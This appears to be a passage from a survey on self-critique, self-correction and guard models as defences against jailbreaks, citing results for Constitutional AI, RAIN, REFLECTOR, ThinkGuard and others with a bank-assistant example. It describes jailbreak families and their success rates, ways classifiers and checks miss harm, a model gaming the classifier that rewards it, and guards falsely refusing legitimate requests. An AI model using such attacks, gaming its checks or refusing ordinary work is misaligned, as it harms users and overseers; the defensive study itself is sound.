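Bai and colleagues used this loop to produce training data for Constitutional AI. They took a model they had trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. People wrote about a quarter of the prompts, and a language model wrote the rest. In one example, the user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. Asked to criticise this reply, the model writes that getting into the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The revised reply advises against it for the same reasons.

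Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision for every prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random for each round. They then took a model that had only learned to predict text and trained it on the revisions from all four rounds, along with ordinary helpful replies. The resulting model was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than a model trained on people's ratings of harm. Improving on that result took a second stage of training, in which a model compared pairs of replies.

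The first revision nearly always removed most of the harm. The benefit of later revisions was harder to see by reading them, but a scoring model trained on human preferences rated the replies as more harmless, though less helpful, after each round. Written critiques helped small models, but large ones did almost as well when asked directly for a rewrite. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the drafts. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

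*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) applies the loop at run time, using one model to write, criticise and revise the reply. Each rewrite prompt includes all the earlier drafts and critiques so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in the paper's tests, or when the critique contains a stop signal such as a high enough score. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists Self-Refine among the methods that improve replies by using more computation at run time instead of in training.

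Madaan and colleagues tested seven tasks, none of them about safety, and scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. For three of the tasks they report the score after each round, averaged over three OpenAI models:

| Task | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a program faster | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Reverse the sentiment of a review | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
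| Write a sentence using 20 to 30 given words | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

Specific feedback worked best. When ChatGPT reversed the sentiment of reviews, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 cases where the loop had failed to improve a program or a solution to a maths problem. In 94% of them, the feedback put the error in the wrong place or suggested the wrong fix. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the model applied it incorrectly.

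The loop of criticising and rewriting improves a reply by whatever standard the prompt sets. Madaan and colleagues acknowledge that people could use such prompting to make text more harmful, and that their method has no safeguard against this.

### What repeated rounds can remove

Suppose a share *h* of the replies is harmful. The critique finds the fault in a harmful reply with probability *d*, and the rewrite then removes it with probability *r*. The rewrite makes a harmless reply harmful with probability *b*. After one round, the harmful share is

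*h*′ = *h*(1 − *dr*) + (1 − *h*)*b*

With *h* = 0.3, *d* = 0.9, *r* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.01, the first term is 0.3 × 0.28 = 8.4% and the second is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.7%. The harmful share falls from 30% to 9.1% after one round and to 3.5% after a second. With more rounds it settles at *b* / (*dr* + *b*), which is 1.4% here, and not at zero, because each round also makes some harmless replies harmful.

If the harmful share starts below that level, the loop raises it. Perhaps one in a thousand replies to ordinary customers is harmful. If *b* is still 1%, a single round raises the harmful share from 0.1% to about 1.0%. The bank can avoid most of this increase by rewriting only the replies that a judge has flagged.

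The formula also assumes that every round has the same chance of finding a fault, including one that the last round missed. If the critique instead always found 90% of the original harmful replies and never found the other 10%, the first round would give the same result, but the 3% of replies with undetectable faults would stay harmful however many rounds followed. The table assumes that the critique can find any new faults the rewrites create.

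| Rounds | Misses are independent | Same faults missed every time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 4.2% |

A developer who measured only the first round couldn't tell these cases apart. In the second case, almost all the benefit comes from the first two rounds, so the bank would be paying for later rounds that add little.

### Rewriting replies to jailbreaks

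In *Break the Breakout*, Kim and colleagues used self-critique against jailbreaks, mainly on Starling and Zephyr, which are not safety-aligned. A separate classifier scores each reply, and the generator critiques and rewrites only those classified as harmful. This repeats until a rewrite passes the classifier or the loop reaches its limit.

When a model without safety training critiques a harmful reply, it sometimes identifies no problem because the reply does what the user asked. To prevent this, the critique prompt states that the conversation is harmful, and the software starts the critique with the words "The problem with this response is that". The rewrite prompt specifies a refusal with reasons, followed by a harmless alternative.

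The table shows attack success by round. In the JSON version, the software puts the user's prompt and the reply into labelled fields before prompting the model for the critique and the rewrite.

| Rounds | Starling | Starling, JSON | Zephyr | Zephyr, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1% | 74.1% | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
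| 10 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

One round of rewriting worked far better than reminders. With reminders, about half of the attacks on Starling and nearly two thirds of those on Zephyr still succeeded. On Llama-2-chat, one round of rewriting reduced attack success from 12% to zero.

For Zephyr without JSON, the same faults seem to survive every round. The first round eliminated 93% of the successful attacks. If the second had done equally well, about 0.4% would have remained instead of 2.9%. New faults can't explain much of the difference, because the classifier keeps most harmless replies out of the loop. Kim and colleagues found that most failures happened in the rewrite. The critique was correct, but the rewrite prompt still contained the jailbreak, and the model followed it again. The JSON version probably works better because the model treats the jailbreak as text to edit.

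These rates are almost certainly too low, because the classifier that controls the loop also scores the final replies. If it misses a harmful reply, the loop stops and the reply counts as a successful defence. It classified 95.6% of replies correctly on a standard test set, so a measured attack success rate of 0.1% is well below its error rate. Re-asking until a validator accepts a reply has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues also limited replies to 128 tokens, so the test could not detect harm that would have appeared later in a longer answer.

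The paper doesn't report running times, but each round adds two calls to the generator and one to the classifier. Judging from its figures, a jailbreak sent to Zephyr went through one round on average, because most replies passed after the first rewrite. A jailbreak whose rewrites kept failing the check would go through all ten rounds and need 20 extra generator calls. An ordinary reply needs only the classifier's check, unless the classifier wrongly flags it.

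### Checking and rewinding during the reply

A model can also reconsider a reply while writing it. In *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023), the model explores several continuations, judges where each one leads and goes back before committing to the next few words. It never writes out what is wrong, so the method is closer to repeated self-examination than to self-critique.

The software starts from the text it has already settled on and has the model propose several short continuations. It picks one and asks the same model whether the text so far is harmful. "Harmless" scores 1 and "harmful" scores −1. It asks twice, with the answer options in a different order each time, and averages the scores in case the model favours one option. Then it has the model propose further text after that continuation, rewinds to the starting point and searches again.

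At each step of a search, the software follows the continuation with the highest value of

*v* + *c* × *p* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *v* is the average score of the texts explored so far that begin with this continuation, and *p* is the probability the model gave it. The software has visited this continuation *n* times and all the alternatives together *N* times. The constant *c*, which was 2 in the tests, sets how much to favour unexplored options. The software therefore tries likely continuations early, but soon turns to others if those keep leading to harmful text. After enough searches, it keeps the most visited continuation and moves on to the next few words.

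Li and colleagues tested RAIN on three sizes of Vicuna with adversarial suffixes. Some suffixes were tailored to a specific model and request. In the transferred attack, they used a single suffix, built on the two smaller models, for all requests.

| Attack and defence | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Vicuna-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix built for each request, no defence | 86% | 83% | 94% |
| Suffix built for each request, with RAIN | 72% | 38% | 19% |
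| Transferred suffix, no defence | 80% | 79% | 34% |
| Transferred suffix, with RAIN | 55% | 32% | 10% |

The larger models benefited more, probably because they are better at recognising harm. Li and colleagues found that LLaMA, the model family behind Vicuna, correctly recognised harm in its own replies 52% of the time with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 81% with 30 billion. Guessing would be right half the time, so the smallest model's judgements gave the search almost no useful information.

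In a test on sensitive questions without adversarial suffixes, RAIN took about four times as long as ordinary generation on three large models. That is still far less computation than writing many complete replies and having the model choose the best. LLaMA-30B was harmless 82% of the time with a single reply, 88% when it chose from 500 replies, and 97% with RAIN. Li and colleagues claim robustness only against static attacks and leave adaptive ones to future work.

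### Whether models can correct themselves without outside help

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found that models trained on human feedback could avoid some kinds of harmful output when instructed to. The ability appeared in models with 22 billion parameters and typically grew with model size and with more of this training. Ganguli and colleagues think it combines instruction-following with an understanding of concepts such as stereotyping and discrimination. Their result supports the rewrite step more directly than the critique, because the models were told to avoid harm rather than to find it in a finished reply.

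Later work disagrees about the model size needed for moral self-correction and about the nature of the ability. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the 22-billion-parameter threshold. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes from tests of models' behaviour and internal states that the models are not morally sensitive and do not use outside feedback effectively.

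A theoretical argument for self-correction comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, who are not the group behind SelfDefend. They treat each draft and its critique as a small training example inside the prompt, made up of a question, a reply and a score. One common way to train a model on people's preferences uses pairs of replies. It models the probability that the first reply is better as

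P(first is better) = e^(*s*₁) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂))

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the scores that the model being trained gives the two replies. Training adjusts the model to make the observed preferences more probable. Wang and colleagues study a simplified task in which the right answer is a fixed linear function of the question and better replies are closer to it. They prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can have internal numbers with which reading two scored replies has the same effect as one such training step. The model can then improve its answer without any change to those numbers.

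The proof shows that a suitable transformer exists, not that any real model works this way. But it leads to a testable prediction that wrong critiques should make the result worse, as wrong labels do in training. Wang and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B on questions designed to reveal social bias and found that its answers improved more when the critiques were more accurate. The model benefited from up to three rounds of correct critiques supplied from outside, but with its own critiques the results got worse after about one round.

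They also tried a single round of checking and rewriting against jailbreaks. On Vicuna-7B, it cut the success rate of adversarial suffixes from 95% to 1%. AutoDAN, which produces more fluent jailbreaks, still succeeded 29% of the time, down from 91%. On Llama-2, checking and rewriting stopped every attack, as did a simple reminder.

The evidence from reasoning tasks is much less encouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models review their answers and try again without outside information. The table shows the share of correct answers.

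| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| Llama-2-70B, school maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

The value of *b* in the revision formula was too high. GPT-4 got 191 of 200 maths questions right at first but only 183 after one round, so it must have spoiled at least eight correct answers, or 4.2% of those it first got right. On the common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 must have spoiled about half of its correct answers. Earlier studies had reported gains because they stopped the loop as soon as an answer matched the known solution, which protected correct answers from revision. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's maths score rose to 97.5%. The classifier in *Break the Breakout* protects harmless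 replies in a similar way, so Kim and colleagues' results are evidence for rewriting with outside feedback, not for unaided self-correction.

Huang and colleagues also question some of the gains from Self-Refine. In the task of writing a sentence from given words, the feedback prompt stated the requirements more clearly than the first prompt. When they put clear requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without revision, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1. The same doubt applies to *Break the Breakout*, whose rewrite prompt contains detailed rules that the generator doesn't see when it writes its draft. A fairer comparison would give the generator those rules from the start.

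Part of the problem may be that models overlook errors in their own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same mistake either into the user's message or into the model's own reply and then let the model continue. When the user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, for example, a model corrected it. When the same sentence appeared as the model's own, the model simply ended its reply. Tsui measures this blind spot as

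1 − (share corrected in its own text / share corrected in the user's text)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its correction rate when an error is in its own text rather than in a user's message. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason in writing before they answer. At that average, a model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user's message would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own text. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot in the open models by 89.3% on average, so they often could correct the error but didn't.

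This suggests the software should present the draft to the critic as someone else's text, in a new prompt. The prompts in *Break the Breakout* already do this by quoting the question and the answer. But the benefit may be small for mistakes a model makes on its own. When Tsui presented models' real errors as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The tests covered maths, logic and facts, so the blind spot for harmful text could be larger or smaller.

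### When harm is easier to judge than a proof

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct an answer doesn't give the right one in the first place. For a maths problem, there is often no reason to expect a better second attempt, because the model has already used what it knew and a request to check again adds no information. After a jailbreak, though, a critique prompt that removes or weakens the attacker's text lets the model apply the safety training that the first prompt overrode.

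Harm is also often easier to spot than a mistake in reasoning. A phishing email that asks for a password looks suspicious on a quick reading, whereas one wrong line can ruin a proof that otherwise looks sound. Madaan and colleagues found that ChatGPT responded to 94% of maths answers with "everything looks good", and Self-Refine improved maths scores by at most 0.2 percentage points. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, report that models' checks on replies to jailbreaks were nearly always accurate.

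Harmful replies are also easier to repair. To fix a wrong proof, the model has to find a correct one, but it can fix almost any harmful reply by refusing to answer. This makes *r* high even if the critique is vague, and may explain why Bai and colleagues got safer revisions from inaccurate critiques. The bank still has to check that the loop isn't replacing useful answers with refusals.

These advantages disappear when the harm isn't visible in the text. An email asking customers to confirm their details may be routine if the bank sends it and fraud if someone else does. A harmless-looking answer may respond to one piece of a harmful request that the user has split up. A fluent jailbreak can also remain persuasive in the critique prompt, which may be why AutoDAN still succeeded 29% of the time.

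Sometimes judging whether a reply is harmful requires checking whether it is correct, as with a proof. If the bank's assistant gives the wrong penalty for repaying a loan early, the customer could lose money, but the reply looks like a correct one. A model that got the penalty wrong in the draft may well approve it in the critique. The bank would do better to give the critic its fee list, or to calculate the penalty in code and use the result as feedback.

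## Models trained to reflect or to apply a written policy

A critique comes only after the model has written a whole draft. Researchers have since had models check their replies while writing them, and then trained models to reflect without being prompted each time. They have also trained guard models to explain their verdicts or to apply the bank's own written policy.

### Pausing a reply to check it

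*Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) describes Progressive Self-Reflection, which pauses the model every 32 tokens. At each pause, the software has the model complete a sentence, hidden from the user, about whether the text so far is harmless or harmful, and compares the probabilities of the two words. If "harmless" is at least as likely, the model continues. Otherwise, the software goes back to the last point that passed and has the model continue from there, or gives a safe fallback reply.

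RAIN also rewinds, but it explores several continuations before keeping any text. Progressive Self-Reflection follows one continuation and rewinds only when a check fails, so the checks are the only extra computation for a reply that passes them.

One check may not be enough. If a jailbreak gets the bank's assistant to write a phishing email, the first 32 tokens might contain only a subject line and a greeting, with the request for a password coming later. Developers can set a fixed number of checks or keep checking until the reply ends. The table shows attack success rates for two models.

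| Kind of attack | Llama-3.1-8B, no checks | One check | Checks to the end | Qwen2.5-7B, no checks | Checks to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply already begun with harmful text | 77.5% | 11.1% | 5.9% | 44.4% | 3.2% |
| Adversarial suffix | 73.9% | 33.8% | 15.8% | 43.5% | 3.4% |
| AutoDAN | 72.9% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 27.0% | 1.0% |
| Prompts rewritten repeatedly by another model | 28.6% | 26.5% | 18.4% | 36.7% | 20.4% |
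| Request disguised as an encrypted coding task | 96.4% | 92.3% | 60.5% | 93.3% | 30.2% |
| Request disguised as a language game | 88.6% | 85.2% | 46.2% | 95.8% | 84.8% |

The checks worked best on the first three kinds of attack. Phan and colleagues explain the weaker results by saying that the method can catch only what the model itself recognises as harmful. That may not fully explain the results on the language games, where the version of Llama without safety training fell from 99.6% to 1.3%, far better than the safety-trained version. Perhaps it ignored the rules of the game and wrote its harmful replies in plain words, which are easier to judge.

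Scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed. When the checks continued to the end of each reply, Llama's score in school maths went from 79.8% to 80.7% and Qwen's from 58.8% to 57.2%, differences that Phan and colleagues attribute to chance. However, these tasks contain nothing that looks harmful, so they don't measure how often the checks interrupt a legitimate reply on a sensitive subject.

More checks take more time, and most customers need none. Phan and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict how many checks a reply will need from the model's internal activations for the prompt and the first few tokens of the reply. They labelled each harmful reply in the training data with the number of checks it took to flag it, and labelled harmless prompts with zero.

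The predictor was tested on an attack that was not in its training data, which supplies the first ten tokens of a harmful reply. With the predictor, the attack succeeded against Llama 8% of the time, and summarising a set of harmless conversations took about 4,000 seconds. With one check on every reply, the attack succeeded 10% of the time and the summaries took 4,822 seconds. The predictor also gives attackers a new target, because a harmful prompt that it fails to detect would get few or no checks.

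Phan and colleagues also compared the method with separate guard models on Qwen2.5-14B. Averaged over eight kinds of attack, the attack success rate was 35% without a defence and 9% with the model's own checks running to the end. It was 11% with NVIDIA's content-safety guard, 10% with Meta's Prompt Guard and 20% with Llama Guard. The model's own checks did about as well as the best guards without needing a second model in memory. The checks and the guards missed different attacks, so a developer might do better by using both. Prompt Guard, for example, stopped every encrypted coding task, while the checks let 31% through.

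Like SelfGrader, the method needs access to the model's probabilities. It also needs control over how the model generates text.

### Strengthening a reminder inside the model

*Self-Guard* (2026), a different method from the 2023 one with the same name, starts with reminders almost identical to those of Xie and colleagues. It then amplifies their effect on the model's activations, the numbers each layer of the network computes as it processes text.

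To find that effect, the researchers ran harmful requests through the model with and without the reminders and recorded the activations at the last token. For each layer, they averaged the two sets and took the difference:

*v* = average with reminders − average without reminders

When a customer sends a message, the software adds the reminders and then changes the activations *h* to

*h* + *λv*

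where *λ* sets the strength. The method therefore pushes the model further in the direction the reminders had already moved it.

The researchers tested this on Qwen3 models in reasoning mode. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the 14-billion-parameter version.

| Test | No defence | Reminders only | Reminders and changed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (plain harmful requests) | 38.0% | 6.8% | 3.0% |
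| SORRY-Bench (plain harmful requests) | 45.9% | 18.2% | 13.0% |
| Prompts rewritten repeatedly by another model | 37.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 33.1% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| FORTRESS | 47.2% | 14.4% | 11.2% |

Earlier tests of reminders left open whether they would help a reasoning model. Here they helped a great deal, accounting for at least 84% of the improvement in every row, so a bank that can only edit its prompt would get most of the benefit. Changing the activations mattered more for the smallest, 4-billion-parameter model, cutting its HarmBench rate from 12.0% to 4.8%.

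*Self-Guard* explains the extra benefit by arguing that reasoning models often recognise a risk and comply anyway. In one example, a user asks for a blog post that recommends an essential oil as a treatment for schizophrenia. With the reminders alone, the model notes that it shouldn't spread harmful information but still writes the post. It declines when its activations are also changed.

The paper measures recognition by looking for words such as "harmful" or "illegal" in the model's reasoning. But the reminders contain the word "harmful", so a model that merely repeats its instructions would count as having recognised the risk. The gap between recognising a risk and refusing the request may therefore be smaller than the paper suggests.

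Developers need access to the model's activations and must choose the layers and strength separately for each model. The method had little effect on most tests of ability, although the 14-billion-parameter model's score on a competition maths test fell from 80% to 73%.

### Training the generator to reflect

A company that trains its own model can teach it to consult safety rules without being reminded of them in each prompt. In December 2024, OpenAI published one such method, deliberative alignment. It uses a safety specification, a document that sets out which requests the model should refuse, answer or handle with care.

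OpenAI first gives a model a prompt and the relevant rules, and has it reason about the rules before it answers. A judge model that also has the rules filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so the model learns to recall the rules in its own reasoning. A further stage of reinforcement learning makes replies that the judge scores highly more likely.

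Constitutional AI used critiques to help produce training data, but the trained model answered directly, whereas a model trained by deliberative alignment reasons about the rules when it responds to a customer. Deliberative alignment requires a written specification, a capable judge and the ability to train the model. A bank that rents a model OpenAI has trained this way gets OpenAI's rules and cannot change them by editing a file.

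In *REFLECTOR*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to interrupt itself when its reply turns harmful. They focus on what they call indirect jailbreaks, which hide the harmful request in a puzzle or a multi-step task. These differ from indirect prompt injections, which come from documents. In the paper's measurements, harmful content appeared in replies to indirect jailbreaks only after about 20 tokens, so safety training that mainly teaches a model to open with a refusal can miss it.

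REFLECTOR has two stages:

1. **Learning from examples.** The model answers 1,500 harmful requests hidden in puzzles, and the software cuts each reply off at a random point. GPT-5 writes a reflection that names the problem and suggests a safer direction, and the model continues from there to a safe ending. Ma and colleagues train the model on the results, along with 500 ordinary instructions.
2. **Learning from rewards.** The model writes eight replies to each prompt. Training then makes replies with above-average rewards more likely.

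A harmless final reply earns a reward of 1 and a harmful one earns 0. If the model reflected, it gains a further *λ* when the final reply is harmless and loses *λ* when it is harmful. With *λ* = 0.3, the best value tested, a harmless reply earns 1.3 with reflection and 1 without. A harmful reply earns −0.3 with reflection and 0 without, which discourages the model from reflecting and then giving a harmful reply anyway. A larger *λ* of 0.8 lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 45.2% to 42.2%.

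The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply. The third column is for the untrained model when prompted to critique itself while it reasons.

| Attack | No defence | Prompt for self-critique | After the examples | After the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request hidden in a puzzle (used in training) | 90.0% | 85.0% | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| Persuasive arguments | 61.7% | 54.4% | 7.3% | 6.4% |
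| Request rewritten within a harmless-looking scenario | 57.3% | 51.5% | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Request split into fragments | 70.2% | 66.0% | 10.1% | 4.5% |
| Toxic messages from real users | 61.5% | 52.5% | 27.6% | 18.8% |

Prompting the model to reflect barely helped, so it is no substitute for training a model to reflect. Most of the improvement came from the training examples. The rewards used in training helped most with messages from real users, but nearly a fifth of those messages still got harmful replies.

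Ma and colleagues used the same combination of classifiers to reward the model during training and to score the final tests. A model can learn to satisfy a particular classifier without becoming as safe as its scores suggest. They also had four other models judge the saved replies, and report that the conclusions were the same.

The trained model needs little extra compute to run. On a set of harmful requests, its replies averaged 303 tokens, up from 296 before training, and took about 6% longer. Its score in school maths rose from 84.5% to 90.2%, perhaps because learning to stop and correct itself also helped with calculations.

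### Guards that give reasons

Developers can also train the guard model instead of the generator. A guard such as Llama Guard 3 normally outputs only a label. Training it to write explanations could improve its judgments, but so could training it on more labels alone. Two studies compared these options using the same guard and the same examples.

In *THINKGUARD*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama Guard 3 on 15,000 labelled exchanges from the BeaverTails dataset. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model had written a critique for each exchange, explaining the correct label. The table gives F1 scores.

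| Test set | Llama Guard 3 | Trained on labels | Trained on labels and critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.645 | 0.837 | 0.823 |
| ToxicChat | 0.434 | 0.560 | 0.635 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.772 | 0.756 | 0.754 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.787 |

Labels alone worked slightly better on BeaverTails, the source of the training data, but the critiques helped on two of the three other datasets. This suggests that training on critiques can help a guard model classify unfamiliar text, though not on every dataset.

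ThinkGuard writes its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation cannot affect the verdict. Any benefit must come from what the guard learned in training. When Wen and colleagues put the explanation first instead, accuracy on BeaverTails fell from 81.2% to 78.1%. Putting the verdict first also saves time, because an application can stop the guard as soon as it has the verdict.

*Reflect-Guard* (Lin, You and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model to reason before giving its verdict, using only 1,000 prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o-mini received the correct label and wrote two to four sentences about the prompt's intent and any disguise. Training took about an hour on one graphics card and adjusted parameters equal in number to about 0.5% of the guard's total.

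The table compares five versions of the guard. The F1 scores and the disguised prompts come from WildGuardTest, which shares its source with half of the training prompts. JailbreakBench is a separate set of 282 attacks.

| Version of Llama Guard 3 | F1 | Disguised harmful prompts caught | JailbreakBench attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.770 | 51.3% | 89.7% |
| Prompted to reflect, no training | 0.761 | 48.7% | 89.7% |
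| Trained on labels | 0.860 | 84.5% | 100.0% |
| Trained on reflections written without the correct label | 0.836 | 84.8% | 98.9% |
| Trained on reflections written with the correct label | 0.842 | 92.1% | 98.2% |

The model trained on labels had the best F1 score and caught every JailbreakBench attack. Reflections raised detection of disguised prompts from 84.5% to 92.1%, but only when their author knew the correct label; otherwise, they did no better than labels alone.

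The full version also flagged more harmless prompts than the label-only version (about 15% compared with about 10%) but caught fewer undisguised harmful ones (81.6% compared with 86.0%), so it had not simply become stricter. Lin and colleagues conclude that it learned to recognise the features of a disguise. That seems plausible, but they trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

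The reflection prompt may have failed because Llama Guard 3 is trained to produce labels, with little training in reasoning. In Wen and colleagues' tests, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its average F1 score from 0.644 to 0.712.

### Guards that read the bank's own policy

ThinkGuard and Reflect-Guard learn what counts as harmful from their training data, so a developer who wants different rules has to collect new examples and train the guard again. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guard models that take the rules as input with each request. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), they reason about a policy that the developer provides and can classify both users' messages and models' replies.

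The bank's policy might forbid messages that ask customers for a password but allow advice on spotting such messages. The guard would read the policy and the assistant's draft, reason about how the rules apply, and return a label for the bank's software to act on. Here the policy is the rail and the guard's reasoning is the validator. If fraudsters switch to fake delivery notices, the bank can add a sentence to the policy the same day.

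A written policy gives a guard model much more guidance than the undefined word "harmful" in LLM Self Defense. It also makes errors easier to investigate, since developers can read the guard's reasoning and see which rule it applied. That reasoning may not accurately describe how the guard reached its label, but it can still reveal an ambiguous rule.

The gpt-oss-safeguard models have about 120 billion or 20 billion parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) lists low, medium and high settings for the amount of reasoning, so a bank could use the low setting for most messages and the high one for doubtful cases.

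Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model was right only 46.3% of the time on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, where GPT-5 scored 43.2%. A bank with one short policy might see better results. The article also reports OpenAI's warning that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. A written policy is therefore most useful when the bank has few labelled examples or expects its rules to change.

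TechInformed reports that gpt-oss-safeguard also beat the original gpt-oss models on the internal test. Those models reason too, so the result suggests that the extra training helped but doesn't show whether reasoning did. A fairer test of reasoning would compare gpt-oss-safeguard with the same model trained on the same data to give only a label.

The reasoning guard's computation and delay may also make it impractical to run on every message, according to TechInformed. Maginative reports that OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of its total computation to safety reasoning in some recent launches. A bank could run a small classifier first and send only suspicious messages to the reasoning guard, but the guard would then not see any harmful messages the classifier missed.

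### Whether more reasoning makes a model safer

General reasoning ability doesn't seem to be enough to prevent harmful replies. Ma and colleagues tested three reasoning models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama with toxic messages from real users. The models gave harmful replies to between 88% and 90% of the messages, compared with 62% for the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B. A larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, gave harmful replies to 50%. These models differ in their training as well as in whether they reason, so the reasoning may not have caused the harm.

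Training on examples of safety reasoning doesn't always make a model safer. *Self-Guard* compares two such methods on Qwen3-14B. STAR-1 reduced the share of harmful replies on HarmBench from 38.0% to 1.3%, while SafeChain raised it to 51.5%. The content of the examples evidently matters more than whether they include reasoning.

The evidence is better for giving a suitable model more time. Phan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues, in which more computation at run time often made OpenAI's o1 models harder to attack. The study also identified attacks that make a model reason less. In Phan and colleagues' own results, checking throughout the reply instead of once more than halved the success rate of adversarial suffixes on Llama. On Qwen2.5-7B, though, the same change reduced the success rate of language games only from 93% to 85%, probably because later checks repeated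 the first one's mistakes.

REFLECTOR provides the strongest evidence of protection against unfamiliar attacks. The attacks used to train it all hid the harmful request in the same kind of puzzle, yet the model also resisted attacks that used persuasion, harmless-looking scenarios or fragmented requests. Results were similar when Ma and colleagues trained it on any one of those three types instead.

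They then tried attacks that were less like the training data. Conversations that move gradually towards a harmful request succeeded 79% of the time on the original model and 9% on the trained one. The success rate of an automatic search for attack strategies fell from 95% to 10%. The hardest test put 16 examples of a model complying with harmful requests into the prompt. That attack always worked on the original model and worked 28% of the time on the trained one.

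It is less clear that the reflection causes this protection. When Ma and colleagues blocked the marker that opens a written reflection, the success rate of the puzzle attack rose only from 7.7% to 9.2%. They conclude that the model has internalised self-correction. But it may instead have learned to refuse such requests, with the written reflection adding little.

Ma and colleagues also report that the puzzle attack succeeded 16.4% of the time against a version without the reflection bonus. This would suggest that reflection helps, but three of that version's five scores are identical to those of the model before reinforcement learning and may have been copied by mistake.

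A cleaner test would train a second model on the same 1,500 puzzle attacks, with plain refusals in place of reflections. The conventionally trained models in the comparison used standard datasets, so they had not trained on the puzzles. Lin and colleagues ran the equivalent test on their guard and found that training on labels alone accounted for the whole improvement in F1.

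## False alarms, delay and the defence's own share of refusals

An F1 score depends on how many of the test prompts are harmful, and in real traffic very few are. Suppose the bank's assistant receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a judge catches 98% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 9% of the others, as Llama 2 did when judging its own replies in the test of LLM Self Defense. The judge would raise 980 correct alarms and 89,910 false ones, so only about 1.1% of its alarms would be correct.

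If a share *p* of requests is harmful, and the judge catches a share *t* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alarms that are right is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 980 | 89,910 | 1.1% |
| 2% | 980 | 19,980 | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 980 | 999 | 49.5% |

Catching all 1,000 harmful requests would leave the first row at 1.1%. Only a lower false positive rate makes much difference.

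Test sets can hide this problem. The guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) caught 96.7% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak and wrongly flagged 9.05% of the harmless ones. Of its alarms, 99% were correct, because the set appears from these figures to have roughly ten harmful prompts for every harmless one. In the bank's traffic, about 1% of the same guard's alarms would be correct.

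If the judge blocks whatever it flags, it stops at most 980 harmful replies, and the bank refuses 89,910 legitimate requests. A customer who sends ten messages has a 61% chance of at least one wrong refusal, or 18% at a false positive rate of 2%, assuming the errors are independent. If the judge only logs its alarms, customers don't notice the false ones, but the harmful replies still go out. If staff spent a minute reviewing each alarm, they would need about 1,500 hours to find the 980 real cases, or 350 hours at the 2% rate.

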